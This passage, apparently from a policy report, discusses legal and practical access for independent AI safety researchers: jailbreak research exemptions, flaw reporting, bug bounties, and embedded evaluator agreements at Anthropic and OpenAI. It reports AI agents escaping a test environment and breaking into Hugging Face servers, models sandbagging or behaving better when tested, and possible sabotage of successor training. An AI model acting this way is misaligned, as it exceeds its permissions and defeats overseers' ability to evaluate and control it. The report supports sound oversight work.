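The Copyright Office thought an exemption might even do harm by implying that similar research without one was illegal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research. The US agency NTIA agreed with the Office on accounts and rate limits but not on every jailbreak. It thought that a researcher who tricks a model into revealing its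 hidden system prompt does circumvent a technological measure. The legal risk is therefore smaller than Longpre and colleagues suggested, but a court could still side with NTIA.

The Office was also skeptical of the safe harbor paper. It found no specific case there of research dropped because of section 1201, and it observed that Southen had finished the Midjourney project despite the bans. The record contained many jailbreak studies done on commercial models without apparent trouble, though one had to limit its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to account suspension. The Office attributed such problems to the companies' control of their own platforms, which no copyright exemption would change. This weakens the argument for the legal safe harbor and strengthens the one for the technical safe harbor.

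Supporters of exemptions can try again with better evidence. Their first comments in the current round are due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

### Reporting flaws

Even fully protected researchers need somewhere to send their results. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper Longpre wrote with 33 others. They argue that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one company. This is a problem because flaws often transfer between models, so a jailbreak for one may well work on its competitors.

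Longpre and Appel propose a standard AI Flaw Report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a report on harmful outputs should also include how often they occur. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every developer, hosting service or government agency that needed it, and would decide how long to wait before telling the public. Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept anonymous reports and to widen their bug bounties beyond security.

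Staff from Google, Microsoft and HackerOne contributed to this paper. In January 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a legal safe harbor that its customers can adopt. The text is close to what Longpre and colleagues had drafted two years earlier. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith AI research from any of its terms that would interfere with it, and promises not to sue even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. The statement covers unintended behavior as well as security holes, and it defines good faith rather than leaving it to the company's sole discretion. But it contains no explicit promise to keep a researcher's account open.

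The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to both halves of the proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, including the company's disclosure procedure. But the clause is in a passage on giving selected evaluators access, so it may not help a researcher with an ordinary account. Companies can also choose not to sign.

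### Company terms in 2026

Companies have adopted the easier parts of the proposal. They have opened more channels for reporting flaws, and some have extended legal protection a little beyond security research. But they have mostly kept the power to decide who acted in good faith and which accounts to close.

After the 2024 paper, Anthropic started a bounty for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions, in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the terms of its main bug bounty, updated in May 2026, still give Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues objected to. Anthropic runs this bounty through HackerOne but uses its own safe harbor wording. The program excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which researchers can report to a separate email address, and Anthropic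 makes no promise in the terms about researchers' accounts. It also asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may, and sets no deadline for that confirmation. Under the 2024 proposal, a researcher could usually publish after 90 days.

OpenAI has gone further on the scope of legal protection with its promise to academic safety researchers. It also lets users appeal through a form mentioned in its *Usage policies* (2025), but these appeals go to the company, and Longpre and colleagues wanted independent review. Klyman and colleagues reported in February 2025 that Google's legal protection covered only traditional security problems and that its policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak Gemini.

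In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems, as Longpre and Appel had urged. It covers attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, provided they succeed at least half the time. It also covers ways of evading account bans, as Southen did to finish the Midjourney study. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, but OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties for some of the most dangerous ones, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers have to apply to take part in these.

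## Company access programs and embedded evaluators

A safe harbor would protect people who test a model without the company's invitation. Companies have been more willing to run access programs, which let them choose the researchers. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program both give API credits to applicants the company selects.

Credits help researchers pay for large test runs on commercial models, which are expensive. But credits don't in themselves let researchers see anything that a paying customer can't. When Longpre and colleagues proposed the safe harbor in 2024, they called access programs an inadequate substitute for independent access because the programs represented too little of the research community, had too little funding and were not independent of corporate incentives. A company that picks the recipients can also favor friendly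 ones. This possibility isn't evidence of bias, but it is grounds for suspicion, because rejected applicants can't tell whether the company has done so unless it explains its decisions.

### Free subscriptions and paid contracts

OpenAI's largest offer to academics is for using its models to do science, not for testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI offered free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). By August 10 it had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, and it decided to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery. In November it raised the total to up to 200,000 people. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, another 50,000 grants go to eligible applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, and every recipient can add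 one or two collaborators.

Choosing among eligible applicants by lottery or queue leaves little room for favoritism. But each new grant is a free subscription to ChatGPT Plus, so participants get the finished product with its filters in place. This is less access than the lowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The subscription also does not give participants permission to attack the model. A participant who tried jailbreaks would presumably have the same standing as any other academic customer, with some legal protection for safety research but no guarantee of keeping the account.

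Specialist evaluation organizations get much deeper access, under contract. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model, including some with fewer safety measures, and let several teams read the model's raw reasoning. Raw reasoning can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has noticed a test. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from the contracts. Testers sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and it never ties payment to the results.

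OpenAI also reviews and approves what the testers publish, citing confidentiality and factual accuracy. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review, so the review doesn't routinely prevent publication. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers.) Still, the right of approval lets OpenAI block publication, and readers can't know what, if anything, it has blocked. One of the published contract clauses makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Another, milder clause exempts noncommercial research on models that are already public.

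### Who controls what an evaluation runs on

An evaluator can depend on a company without any such veto. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, developed a framework for tracing this kind of dependence, which they call PAAI after its four parts:

- **Power** covers two things. Design authority is control over what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs.
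- **Access** means the terms on which evaluators get those resources, such as eligibility, time limits and rules on publication.
- **Adequacy** is about whether the resources allow a rigorous test, and whether the test suits the place where people will use the model.
- **Independence** is the ability to choose targets, publish, and keep testing new models without needing a provider's approval.

Under the coding rules, company credits count as only partly the evaluator's own resource, whereas a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own because the funder can't take it back at will during the funded period.

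Adan and colleagues searched papers, reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, assessed 47 and kept 12. Some projects contributed data or limited design work to tests that others controlled, which Adan and colleagues call "extractive collaboration". In "dependent innovation", African researchers led the design but couldn't run or sustain the tests without someone else's infrastructure. In "constrained independence", they also controlled at least part of the infrastructure but lacked the resources to expand or continue. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent.

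To test whether this problem was due to scarcity in Africa, Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten government AI safety institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, and there is no record of a Kenyan role in running the models. Work was divided similarly among the other members, most of which were from high-income countries.

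Overlapping definitions make the main finding less surprising. An evaluator who relies on resources that a provider can withdraw lacks infrastructure authority, and is unlikely to count as fully independent for the same reason. The evidence of how often evaluators are in that position is more useful, though twelve projects can't establish how common it is elsewhere. Adan and colleagues describe PAAI as a first version and their sample as a map of visible projects. They also note that Kenya's role in the exercise doesn't establish whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone. Two of the twelve projects ran no models, and the framework leaves out legal protection for auditors.

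HELM fits the pattern, even though Stanford is a rich university. The team had complete design authority and still couldn't test PaLM.

### The pledges of September 2026

A security incident led companies to offer some evaluators far more access. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

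On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

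Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models also increasingly recognize tests, so a model may behave better during an evaluation than elsewhere. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

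Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the point about procedures is hard to dispute, because outsiders can't learn how a company monitors its own systems by prompting a model. Evaluators could also use training records to investigate questions they can't settle by testing the finished model. TechCrunch interviewed several evaluators, and Сизов (2026) reports the interviews in Ukrainian in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wanted to check whether a model had ever tried to undermine its own safety training. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI suggested comparing saved versions of a model to find out when a worrying behavior began. The evaluators generally welcomed the pledges but wanted the details settled, ideally in law, because otherwise they might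 end up as vendors working on the companies' terms.

### Conditions for embedding

Within a week more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a body that publishes standards for outside evaluation. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier company owns them, does other significant business with them or makes their pay depend on what they find.
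2. Each company takes in several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' data.
4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding is safe even if they reach some.
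5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for organizations that stood to gain from these rules, including METR and Transluce. Many others are professors with no obvious stake.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as a written example of such conditions. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access, computing power and time for a thorough test, and that they be free to choose their scope and methods and present their own findings. The minimum technical access is open-ended queries, although access to internals is preferable. A university lab could therefore meet AEF-1 without entering a company's building, but the letter's fifth condition is much more demanding.

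GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, starting with whether the models are aligned and how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI listed its own preferences as four areas of work and seven principles, one of which was to allow time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

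That delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, which the company may prefer to keep quiet.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that this access produces useful results. The distinction in the title matters because an evaluator may read a company's most sensitive records and still be able to publish only a conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. This is an improvement if the evaluator is independent, but it is much weaker than HELM's practice of posting every prompt and output for anyone to check.

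### Anthropic's first evaluators

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see, and that there was no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Whether Accenture meets the Forum's first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic and Anthropic's rivals.

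Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can see the material and share reasoned conclusions.

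In November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models significantly, which METR could not have found by testing a public model. The report raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors and prompted calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

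### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's relationship with METR became part of a staff dispute. Around the start of October, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust.

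Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said she had received access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. All three denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they also denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

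OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations of its information policies, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. ABC News reports that OpenAI also denied the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out". Without the details, outsiders can't tell which side is right.

Embedded evaluation may suffer either way. Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and employees who saw METR's main contact escorted out may decide to say less. The three also wrote in their joint letter that they feared OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access.

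### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI did keep working with METR. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four "embedded assessors". The others are Apollo Research; Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting models' internals; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

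| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months; selected models, training versions, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform |
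| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards); later, probably, OpenAI's monitoring | Samples of the model's versions, its behavior and the monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

METR sets its own priorities, but only within the training run that the two sides selected. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but helping a company debug its training is a different job from reporting on the company to the public.

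Transluce has published the most complete terms. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the embedded team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model.

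Apollo Research works under similar rules. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Claims based on conversations with employees need either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to provide a statement, Apollo Research may say so publicly. Transluce may list the access requests that OpenAI turned down. These rights are valuable because they at least let readers learn where the evidence has gaps.

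The agreements do well on some of the Forum's conditions. OpenAI took in several organizations with different skills, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. But the Forum allowed redactions only for critical interests, and "other non-public information" could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, because risks that arise before release were a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce can report its findings about those models to the board committee but not to the public.

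The agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, employees are likely to hesitate before making contact.

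OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce intends to follow up in early 2027 with broader access. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because the partners are credible and OpenAI started it voluntarily. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, a pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

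### The place of university researchers

None of OpenAI's four assessors is a university, nor is any evaluator that Anthropic has named. The terms help explain this, since a team has to work on site for weeks or months, pass the company's screening and accept that the company may redact its evidence. These terms would be difficult for a professor with courses to teach or a doctoral student whose thesis has to contain the evidence.

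Academics have had more influence on the rules. Professors from Berkeley, Princeton, Stanford, MIT and Cambridge signed the Forum's letter, and Stephen Casper, now at Harvard, signed it and co-wrote GovAI's recommendations. The signatories asked companies to use embedding to supplement, not replace, "broader forms of access for independent researchers".

Universities could also compare models across companies, which the pilots don't attempt. OpenAI's four assessors each study a different question with different access, and only at OpenAI, so their reports won't show whether OpenAI's models are safer than Anthropic's or Google's. That comparison requires running the same tests on every company's models, as in HELM. University labs could also repeat some of Transluce's work. Transluce can publish results only on released models, so a lab with ordinary accounts could rerun any of its tests that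 need only prompts, but could not check the findings that rest on raw reasoning or internal transcripts.
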